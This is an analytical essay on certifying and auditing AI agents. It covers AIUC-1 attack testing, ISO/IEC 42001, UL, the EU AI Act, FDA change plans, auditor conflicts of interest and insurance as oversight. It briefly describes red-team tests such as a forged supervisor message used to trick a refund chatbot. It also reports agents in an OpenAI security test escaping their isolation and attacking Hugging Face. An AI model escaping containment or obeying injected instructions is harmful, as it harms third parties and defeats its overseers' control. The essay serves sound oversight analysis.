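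Some requirements concern documents, such as plans for what to do after a failure, and others call for tests by outsiders. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement for third parties to test at least every three months for harmful outputs, including high-risk advice, bias and deception. This would cover an insurer's chatbot that recommended red wine for a heart condition. A separate requirement covers replies outside the agent's intended scope, which would include the same chatbot recommending shares to buy.

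According to Limebear, who writes for the certified voice-AI company ElevenLabs, certification usually takes four to eight weeks. It begins with a search for gaps in the company's safeguards and policies, which the company then fixes. Next, AIUC attacks the system that customers use, trying to make it invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or obey instructions hidden in its input (prompt injection). Finally, an independent auditor reviews the evidence.

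Each simulated attack is modelled on a real incident, so the tests resemble a regression suite that many companies share. A test based on the Air Canada case might have a bereaved customer ask for a refund after travelling, and a harder variant might add a forged message from a supervisor approving the refund. AIUC can revise the standard every quarter as new kinds of failure appear, which should make the suite go out of date more slowly. But like any regression suite, it can't show how often a system fails in ordinary use.

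The range of possible attacks is also large. Harvey, a legal AI company, reports that AIUC-1's classification has 86 risk categories and 73 attack categories. Testing each attack category once against each risk category would take 6,278 tests. Some combinations would make no sense, but others would need many tests with different wordings.

### What the announcements leave out

Three companies have published the number of tests behind their AIUC-1 certificates:

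| Company | What the testers tested | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Voice agents | 5,835, in 14 risk categories |
| UiPath | Three products for automating office work | More than 2,000 |
| KPMG | One platform, aIQ Capture | More than 900 |

ElevenLabs wrote that its tests confirmed the agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment". UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* names the three products (IXP, Agents and Autopilot) and the auditor, Schellman. KPMG (2026) mentions tests for invented facts, prompt injection and unsafe content. None of the three announcements gives the number of failures or the share of tests an agent had to pass.

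That omission makes the counts hard to interpret. If ElevenLabs' agents passed 99 per cent of the 5,835 tests, they failed about 58, and if they passed 95 per cent, they failed about 292. Readers need to know both how many tests were run and how many were failed. The companies here report only the number of tests, while Singh found developers reporting a failure rate of zero without the number of tests. It would also help to know whether the 5,835 tests were all different scenarios or a smaller set that the testers repeated or reworded.

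The fourteen categories average about 417 tests each. If the voice agents passed every test and the tests were independent, both generous assumptions, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for a category of that size at about 1 in 139. This bound would not apply to real calls, because the testers did not sample them.

A higher test count doesn't mean a safer product, either. If UiPath's testers divided their work evenly among its three products, each had fewer than about 700 tests, while KPMG's single platform had more than 900. A platform that can only read documents might also need far fewer tests than an agent that can send payments.

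The audit reports contain more detail than the announcements. According to Limebear, the certified company gets a report with a full breakdown of the results, and the standard produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, offers its report through an online customer portal, including the scope of the certificate and detailed test results. A business about to buy an agent can therefore ask for the numbers, but someone who phones a company and reaches a voice agent will see no report and probably no badge.

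Public registers don't necessarily show which product was certified or how it performed in tests. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) describes AIUC-1 as verifying "a specific AI system or product" but does not name the product. It gives the date, 26 February 2026, and the version of the standard, but no test results.

The missing name matters because the company seeking the certificate has a lot of freedom over its scope. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions and tools the audit covered. An airline could certify an agent that only answers questions and later use the badge to reassure customers about one that also issues refunds.

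Zeltser also warns that a company can meet some safety and society requirements with documents alone. CompliancePoint lists compulsory outside tests for several kinds of harmful output, so the warning presumably applies to other controls in those areas. This is a good reason to ask for results by category, because a large total could come mostly from the categories that are easiest to test automatically.

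### Certified platforms and the agents built on them

ElevenLabs' customers have built more than three million voice agents on its platform, each with its own instructions and often its own tools. Tests of the platform are useful evidence about the safeguards these agents share, but weaker evidence about what any one agent will tell a caller. Customers who want a certificate for their own agent must go through certification themselves, though ElevenLabs estimates that up to 75 per cent of the requirements are already met when they start.

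The Italian property website Immobiliare.it obtained certification for a voice agent that answers enquiries about homes. According to Limebear, certification took four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. Because it takes so little work, small companies can realistically certify the system their customers use instead of relying on a supplier's badge. But two hours leaves little time to tailor the tests. A general suite would miss errors about details in the site's own listings, such as whether a flat allows dogs or has a lift, unless somebody added cases for them.

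AIUC-1 may soon reach many more companies. Bramwell (2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*) reported in October that AIUC had partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' body, to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used audit of how companies protect data. Its involvement could give AIUC-1 some outside authority, which it has so far lacked because AIUC accredits the auditors itself.

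### ISO/IEC 42001 and the company behind the product

ISO/IEC 42001 is older than either scheme and certifies a management system for AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit by an accredited certification body. In the first stage, the auditor reads the company's documents and examines the design of the management system. In the second, the auditor checks whether the company carries out its policies and manages its AI risks in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

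At the insurer, the auditor might first read a policy that requires every new version of the chatbot to pass the regression suite before release. In the second stage, the auditor might pick five releases from the past six months and ask for each one's test records and who approved it. If two of the records were missing, the insurer would have a problem. If all five were in order, the auditor would have good evidence that the insurer follows its policy, but the suite itself could still be poor.

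Some companies hold both kinds of certificate. UiPath obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification shortly before AIUC-1, with Schellman as auditor for both. It says ISO/IEC 42001 covers governance and AIUC-1 covers how agents behave. The two complement each other reasonably well, because tests can show that an agent resisted a set of attacks in March, and an audit of procedures gives some reason to think that somebody will test it again after the next update.

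Other standards have similar rules about procedures. HITRUST, which certifies information security, mostly in health care, requires companies to document, test and approve every change of AI model before deployment. If the model comes from a supplier, the company must also read the release notes. This is sensible, but release notes are unlikely to list the questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The company would have to find those errors with its own tests.

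### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires an assessment of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants, marks students' work, scores people's credit or prices individuals' health insurance. A chatbot that only answers customers' questions about their insurance policies would normally not be classed as high-risk. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery and lifts is also high-risk where European law already requires an outside check of the product.

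Before a provider sells a high-risk system, the Act requires it to manage the system's risks, keep technical records, arrange for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds it has defined beforehand. This prevents the common abuse of looking at the score first and then deciding it was good enough. But the provider chooses the threshold, and the Act does not set a maximum failure rate.

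For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system and records, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the letters found on electrical goods sold in Europe. In the terms Carnahan and Phelps use for toasters, this is a maker's declaration, not certification. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed an outside check. Their certificates last up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products, and the body can renew them after a reassessment.

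The Act, as passed in 2024, set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were running late. A provider therefore has to check the amended law for the date that applies to its system.

### When the certified system changes

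Suppose the insurer's chatbot has a certificate. Within a month, the insurer rewrites a line of the instructions to make the chatbot friendlier, switches to its supplier's newest model, and adds a tool that lets the chatbot file claims. Customers are then using a system that no certifier has examined.

**UL** has the strictest rule. Its terms require the company to report every change to the product, and any other change that might affect compliance, such as a new owner or development site. UL then decides whether to reassess the product. If the company fails to report a change, the certificate becomes invalid and the company must stop using it. The insurer would have to report all three changes, even the friendlier wording.

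Taken literally, the rule is hard to follow. A company that edits its chatbot's instructions once a week would send UL about 156 notices over the life of the certificate. The terms don't define a change, so it is unclear whether adding a page to the documents that the chatbot consults would count. The answer probably depends on how UL describes the product in its files, because the terms forbid using the mark on a product that deviates from that description. Any model update is a deviation if the description names an exact version, but a completely different model might still fit if it names only the supplier.

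The insurer also cannot report a change it doesn't know about. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the chatbot could lose its certificate while the insurer, UL and the customers still believe it is valid. Some suppliers let companies stay on a fixed version of a model for a limited time, and a certificate for a specific version makes little sense without such an arrangement. Even then, the supplier will eventually withdraw the old version, quite possibly before the three years are over.

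A UL certificate can also lapse even if the chatbot hasn't changed. When UL revises its requirements, it sets a date after which the company must stop using the certificate, unless UL allows it to continue after a further assessment. Slone's ability to update the outline quickly could shorten the useful life of certificates that companies have already paid for. That may be right for safety, as it was when Intertek reviewed its toaster files, but a buyer can't assume that a certificate described as "valid for three years" will last that long.

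**AIUC-1** handles change mainly by retesting. The certificate lasts 12 months, and according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the company needs new technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. The testers would then attack the chatbot as it is that day, with the new model and the new tool. This catches unreported changes, including any the supplier made without notice.

The disadvantage is the delay, since a company that updates its agent every week produces about 13 versions in a quarter and the testers see only one. Anthropic's instruction for Claude Code to keep its answers short was in use for four days before the company withdrew it. A single day of testing each quarter would have had about a 4 per cent chance of falling within that period. Buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results because, as Zeltser notes, the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

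**ISO/IEC 42001** certificates normally stay valid after all three changes because the management system is the same. At the next yearly audit, the auditor might check whether the insurer assessed the risks of letting the chatbot file claims, but customers could have been using the tool for eleven months by then.

**The EU's AI Act** requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. If the insurer's system were high-risk, the friendlier wording would probably not count. The new model might count, depending on whether it affected accuracy or another requirement. The tool for filing claims would be the clearest case, because a system built to answer questions would now be used to file claims.

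Requiring a new assessment only after a substantial change avoids a lot of paperwork over trivial edits. However, the provider is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and usually carries out any new assessment too. Small edits can also have larger effects than expected. An engineer deciding whether to reassess Claude Code would very likely have called the instruction about short answers minor.

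### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another way of handling updates to medical devices that use AI. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device must send the agency a new application. Since a December 2022 change in the law, the manufacturer can instead include a plan for future changes in its original application. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan and published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

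In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure and the device keeps its intended use. The ordinary rules still apply to any change outside the plan.

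The plan for a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the new version detects at least 90 per cent of strokes in a separate test set. The plan should also fix the size of that set. With 300 stroke scans, a measured rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so a version that really detects only 88 per cent could plausibly pass by chance.

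An average can also hide losses, as the studies of updated language models showed. The new version might find 12 strokes that the old one missed and miss 10 that the old one found, so the plan could limit the number of newly missed strokes as well as the overall rate. The manufacturer can only plan this way for changes it can foresee, and a stroke program with one narrow task has far fewer unforeseeable changes than a chatbot.

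The EU has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and documented it in the original assessment. A provider can therefore keep its assessment valid through a series of updates, but it must predict how they will affect performance.

| Scheme | Object certified or assessed | Behavioural tests | Interval between checks | Effect of a change |
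|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 3115 | One version of a product, for a stated use | None by UL as of May 2026; UL reviews documents | Yearly surveillance; new certificate after three years | The company must report it, or the certificate becomes invalid |
| AIUC-1 | An agent that the company chooses | More than 900 to 5,835 in three announced cases | Tests every three months; full audit every year | The next quarterly test covers the new version |
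| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system | None required from the auditor | Yearly surveillance; new certificate after three years | The certificate normally stays valid |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | By the provider, against its own thresholds | Up to four or five years where an outside body certifies | A substantial modification requires a new assessment |
| FDA change plans | A medical device that uses AI | By the manufacturer, under a procedure the FDA has authorised | With each planned change | Planned changes can go ahead; other significant ones need a new application |

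A private certifier could adopt the FDA's approach without waiting for a law. UMass Chan Medical School, which has a laboratory that assesses AI, already publishes a list of changes that may lead to a reassessment. The list includes a new model version, material changes to the instructions, new sources for the documents the system retrieves, weaker or different safeguards, and a new use or group of users. The laboratory decides whether the system needs a limited or a full reassessment.

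When it issues the certificate, the certifier could agree with the insurer on the tests for each kind of change. If the insurer edited the tone of the instructions, it would run the regression suite and send the certifier the result. A new model would also need 3,000 fresh questions from real customers and an independent judge of the answers. Adding a tool for filing claims would require a full assessment, because the old tests contain no claims. The insurer could then fix a clumsy sentence the day it noticed the problem, and the certificate would state which version the certifier had last tested and how.

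## Does it matter who chooses, pays and insures the certifier?

A certifier that retests a changed system sometimes has to fail a paying client's product. Suppose an airline pays $50,000 a year to have its refund chatbot certified. If the certifier fails a new version, the airline may switch to a more lenient rival. If the certifier passes a version it should have failed, it keeps the fee and often faces no consequences, because customers rarely trace a bad answer back to a certifier. Even when they do, the contract may limit the certifier's liability, as UL's terms do.

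The certifier also has a reputation to protect, since a careful company gains little from a mark that anyone can get. It is hard to settle by argument which incentive is stronger, but researchers have measured the outcome for pollution audits and website privacy seals.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, some highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). That was well below the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

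Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to see what would happen if plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under a new system:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
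| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | About 6% |

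Engineers from independent colleges checked the auditors' reports by returning to a sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Under the usual system, many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention. Under the new system, auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

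Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives, not from a more honest group of auditors.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes together. They argue that the changes support one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still get work, even with repeat measurements. The higher fee is unlikely to explain the result by itself, since it was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, while doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more.

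A regulator could assign AI certifiers in the same way and have a second laboratory retest one system in five. Retesting a chatbot would be harder than remeasuring a chimney, though. The typical repeat visit in Gujarat came ten days after the audit, and a developer might change its chatbot in that time, so it would have to keep the tested version available. The regulator would also need to allow for chance, because one honest laboratory could find three failures in 3,000 questions and another could find six.

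### Privacy seals on websites

In the early 2000s a website could pay for a seal meant to show visitors that it respected their privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail it received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without the seal.

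A seal should raise a visitor's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the operators of dubious sites were especially keen to get the seal and the checks were too weak to keep them out. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

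TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, replying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if that is true, the seal could still have misled visitors, many of whom probably took it as a promise of good behaviour in general. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send, so a site could follow them and still send its subscribers large amounts of junk.

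A rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only three of its 287 certified sites, about 1 per cent, failed SiteAdvisor's tests, though with so few sites the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, so a certifier paid by its clients isn't always lax. But its checks were slow, and its website listed only 631 certificates when TRUSTe had more than 1,500 members. BBBOnLine later closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because too few sites had joined.

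### Breast implants and the 737 MAX

A certifier can miss a danger when it doesn't test the product itself. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which audited its quality system and reviewed its design documents, but European rules did not require the certifier to test the implants. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. PIP knew about most audits in advance, and its staff hid the evidence.

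French inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on evidence of a problem.

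PIP's certificate rested on much the same kind of evidence as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or UL's document review. TÜV Rheinland's auditors could have been honest and still missed the fraud, because PIP's records described a product it wasn't making. An unannounced visit and a sample from the production line, as in UL's toaster inspections, might well have exposed the fraud.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the people checking a product work for its maker. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design for the agency. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. False readings contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

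Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. A committee of the House of Representatives investigated and, in its 2020 report, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of the responding employees who did this approval work had perceived undue pressure. The FAA kept the final say, but it had delegated so much of the work that it no longer understood an important part of the plane.

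### Licensed verifiers

Private experts may still understand AI better than a government does, and several proposals try to use their knowledge under public supervision. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes and criticises the main versions. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must pay one of them for oversight. The policy writer Dean Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which certified developers get protection from lawsuits over harm. Supporters argue that fixed rules can't keep up with AI, and that verifiers competing for clients will write better standards and keep them current.

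Competition could also reward leniency. A reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, asked what would stop a careless verifier from certifying developers with as little oversight as possible. Ball replied that the state would supervise the verifiers, and that if it withdrew a verifier's licence, every developer the verifier had certified would lose its legal protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid careless verifiers.

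But a penalty this severe is hard to use. If a verifier had certified 40 companies and one of them caused serious harm, the state would have to remove protection from the other 39 too. Ball accepts that a state would do this only after quite serious harm, and thinks that is why verifiers would take care to prevent such harm. Gujarat's experience is discouraging, because the regulator there could also strike off dishonest auditors, but 29 per cent of audits still falsely reported compliance.

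American legislators have begun to act on these ideas. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general, but it failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut passed a more cautious law in May 2026. According to a Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysis, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy in a pilot programme. Certification would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. The pilot begins on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, so it will be some time before anyone can tell whether it works.

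A Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. According to BillTrack50, large developers of the most advanced models would need an independent audit every year, and very large ones would also need continuing assessments by licensed verifiers. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the revenue thresholds as $50 million and $5 billion and mentions conflict-of-interest rules for the verifiers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in House committees in September. IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that an earlier draft would have given verifiers a liability shield. This would have removed one of the few ways a verifier could lose money by being wrong.

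### The case for making insurers the verifiers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that under these plans developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies selling bonds could shop around for a good rating, and the agencies were under pressure to give one. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

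The government could police the verifiers, but to do it well, officials would need enough expertise to check their judgments. As Weil points out, a government with that much expertise would have little need for private verifiers.

Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. An insurer has to pay claims if it underestimates a risk and loses the client if it overestimates it. The insurer could employ the same experts a verifier would, or hire an outside laboratory, which would then answer to a client that loses money when the laboratory makes mistakes.

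This approach would also work fairly well with frequent updates. Business liability policies usually last a year and cover a company's operations as a whole, so an ordinary model update would not end the cover. But the insurer would reassess the risk after a major new training run or an unexpected new capability.

People trust the Underwriters Laboratories mark even though manufacturers pay for certification. Weil argues that the organization earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, and that manufacturers' fees do less damage now because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt. Those buyers want safe appliances, which gives manufacturers a reason to pay for serious tests. But AI can harm people who never chose to use it. If an attacker's AI agent breaks into a company's network, that company had no say in which agent the attacker bought.

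Weil is right about outsiders, but buyers' caution doesn't explain UL's record very well. People who bought hair dryers had good reason to fear electrocution, but few could tell a safe dryer from a dangerous one. Pressure from a federal agency probably did more to improve the standard.

### What insurers will and won't cover

Many insurers would prefer not to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 news report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, but they pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client. Even OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million in cover.

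A legal requirement would create demand for insurance, but it wouldn't by itself make anyone sell it at an affordable price. Weil thinks leading developers can afford high premiums. If a developer had to slow down because it couldn't pay them, Weil would regard that as the system working as intended.

Insurers also have little data on how often AI causes losses or how large they are. Weil notes that insurers have priced new risks before, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026), a research fellow at AIUC, adds that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply to see how it fails, which they can't do with a reactor. Trout finds the nuclear record encouraging. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of running a reactor, which proved roughly right, while a government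 report at the time had estimated one in 20,000 years.

But an insurer can make money without examining its clients closely. Trout notes that insurance against cyberattacks is profitable overall even though insurers struggle to price individual clients' risks. They can base premiums on a client's size, industry and scale of operations. CSIS argues that the cyber insurance market never developed a proper way to verify clients' security in about 20 years, though Trout says insurers have recently begun scanning clients' systems continuously. Premiums based on size would discourage AI companies from expanding recklessly, but they wouldn't reward a careful developer or help a buyer compare two chatbots.

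An insurer also loses money only when someone makes a successful claim. If customers never discover a chatbot's mistake, the airline's insurer pays nothing. Insurers can gain from making harm difficult to prove. According to Trout, after some cyberattacks insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with clients, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may have reduced the insurers' legal risk, but it made it harder for clients to prevent another attack.

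Catastrophes are the hardest case. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million expects to lose only $50,000 a year. It would have little reason to spend much on prevention, just as British boiler insurers with £100 at stake sometimes didn't inspect. Without a limit on the policy, the insurer might go bankrupt and still leave most of the damage unpaid. CSIS also warns that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once, so an insurer couldn't rely on most of its clients avoiding losses in any given year.

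Weil accepts that for such extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have the government monitor the risks that premiums don't reflect. Leading developers might also have to share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused. Trout would like developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders, so that each would lose money from the others' carelessness.

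Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses would help prevent catastrophes. In July 2026, for example, AI agents in an OpenAI security test got around their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Better containment would reduce the risk of both this kind of incident and a much worse one. The argument is less convincing for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because there might be no smaller losses beforehand to alert the insurer.

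### AIUC's combined roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports Zack Korman's criticism that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. An easier standard or easier tests could bring AIUC more certification fees and insurance customers. Outside firms audit the paperwork, but the client chooses the auditor, and the auditor may hope for repeat business.

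AIUC's founders say the insurance keeps them honest. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Rune Kvist said that the rating agency Moody's, unlike AIUC, had little to lose financially when its ratings proved wrong, apart from its clients' trust. Rajiv Dattani said that established insurers carry the risk and pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies. If losses are large, AIUC gets much less or nothing, and Kvist expects the insurers would stop working with it. Kvist also told Fortune (2025) that insurance requires the company to track what goes wrong, which should help it improve the tests.

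AIUC has a better incentive than a certifier that only collects fees, but while it could lose future income, the other insurers would pay the claims. It has less at stake when a certified company doesn't buy the insurance or when the policy doesn't cover a particular harm. It also receives certification fees straight away, while claims can take years to arrive.

AIUC's incentive to be careful depends largely on how much of its income comes from certification and how much from insurance. Suppose it made $50,000 from certifying an agent and expected $10,000 from the related insurance. Passing a doubtful agent would then be profitable even if a claim wiped out the insurance income, unless the insurers noticed a pattern and ended the partnership. If the two amounts were reversed, AIUC would have a much stronger reason to be careful. A buyer would want to know the split, and whether certified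 agents lead to fewer claims than similar agents without a certificate.

### Do official certificates protect large companies?

Some critics would keep the government out of certification altogether. In *Certified Uncertain*, a post for the Committee for Justice, Depp argues that mandatory audits and official certificates would help large developers keep out competitors. Big companies can hire specialised lawyers, place experts on standards committees and spread fixed costs over more revenue. An audit costing $1 million would take 2 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $50 million, but only 0.02 per cent for one earning $5 billion.

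The FRONTIER Act's thresholds would partly reduce the burden on smaller companies, because a start-up with less than $50 million in revenue would not need the yearly audit. But a company just above the threshold would still have a heavier burden than its largest rivals. Kevin Frazier, a law-school programme director whom Depp quotes, argues that testing takes a lot of resources but is necessary to build confidence and encourage people to adopt AI. If he is right, certification might help some smaller companies, which customers otherwise have less reason to trust.

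Depp also worries that an official certificate would make people overconfident. Companies could advertise it as proof of safety, and jurors might mistake it for a government guarantee. Injured people could also lose their right to sue. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal approval of a medical device barred certain state-law claims about its approved design and labelling.

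Supporters of certification can avoid the legal problem by not giving certified companies immunity. Weil's insurance plan offers none, and Connecticut's law offers only partial help in court. Ball has suggested that above a certain level of harm, a certificate could create only a presumption that the developer took proper care, and the victim could try to disprove it.

Preventing overconfidence is harder. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments could have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own reviews, but that reliable tests are still very hard to build. If an outside assessor uses a poor test, customers may trust the result more than they would have trusted the developer's own, with little reason to.

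Depp would prefer developers to publish safety cases that customers, insurers and competing auditors could challenge. That could suit a bank buying an AI agent, because the bank can demand the test results, hire its own expert and refuse to buy. It offers much less to outsiders whom the agent might harm, since they take no part in the negotiations. Competition among auditors wouldn't necessarily help them either. Auditors in Gujarat competed for clients, and they sometimes charged less for a report than it cost to take the measurements it was supposed to contain.
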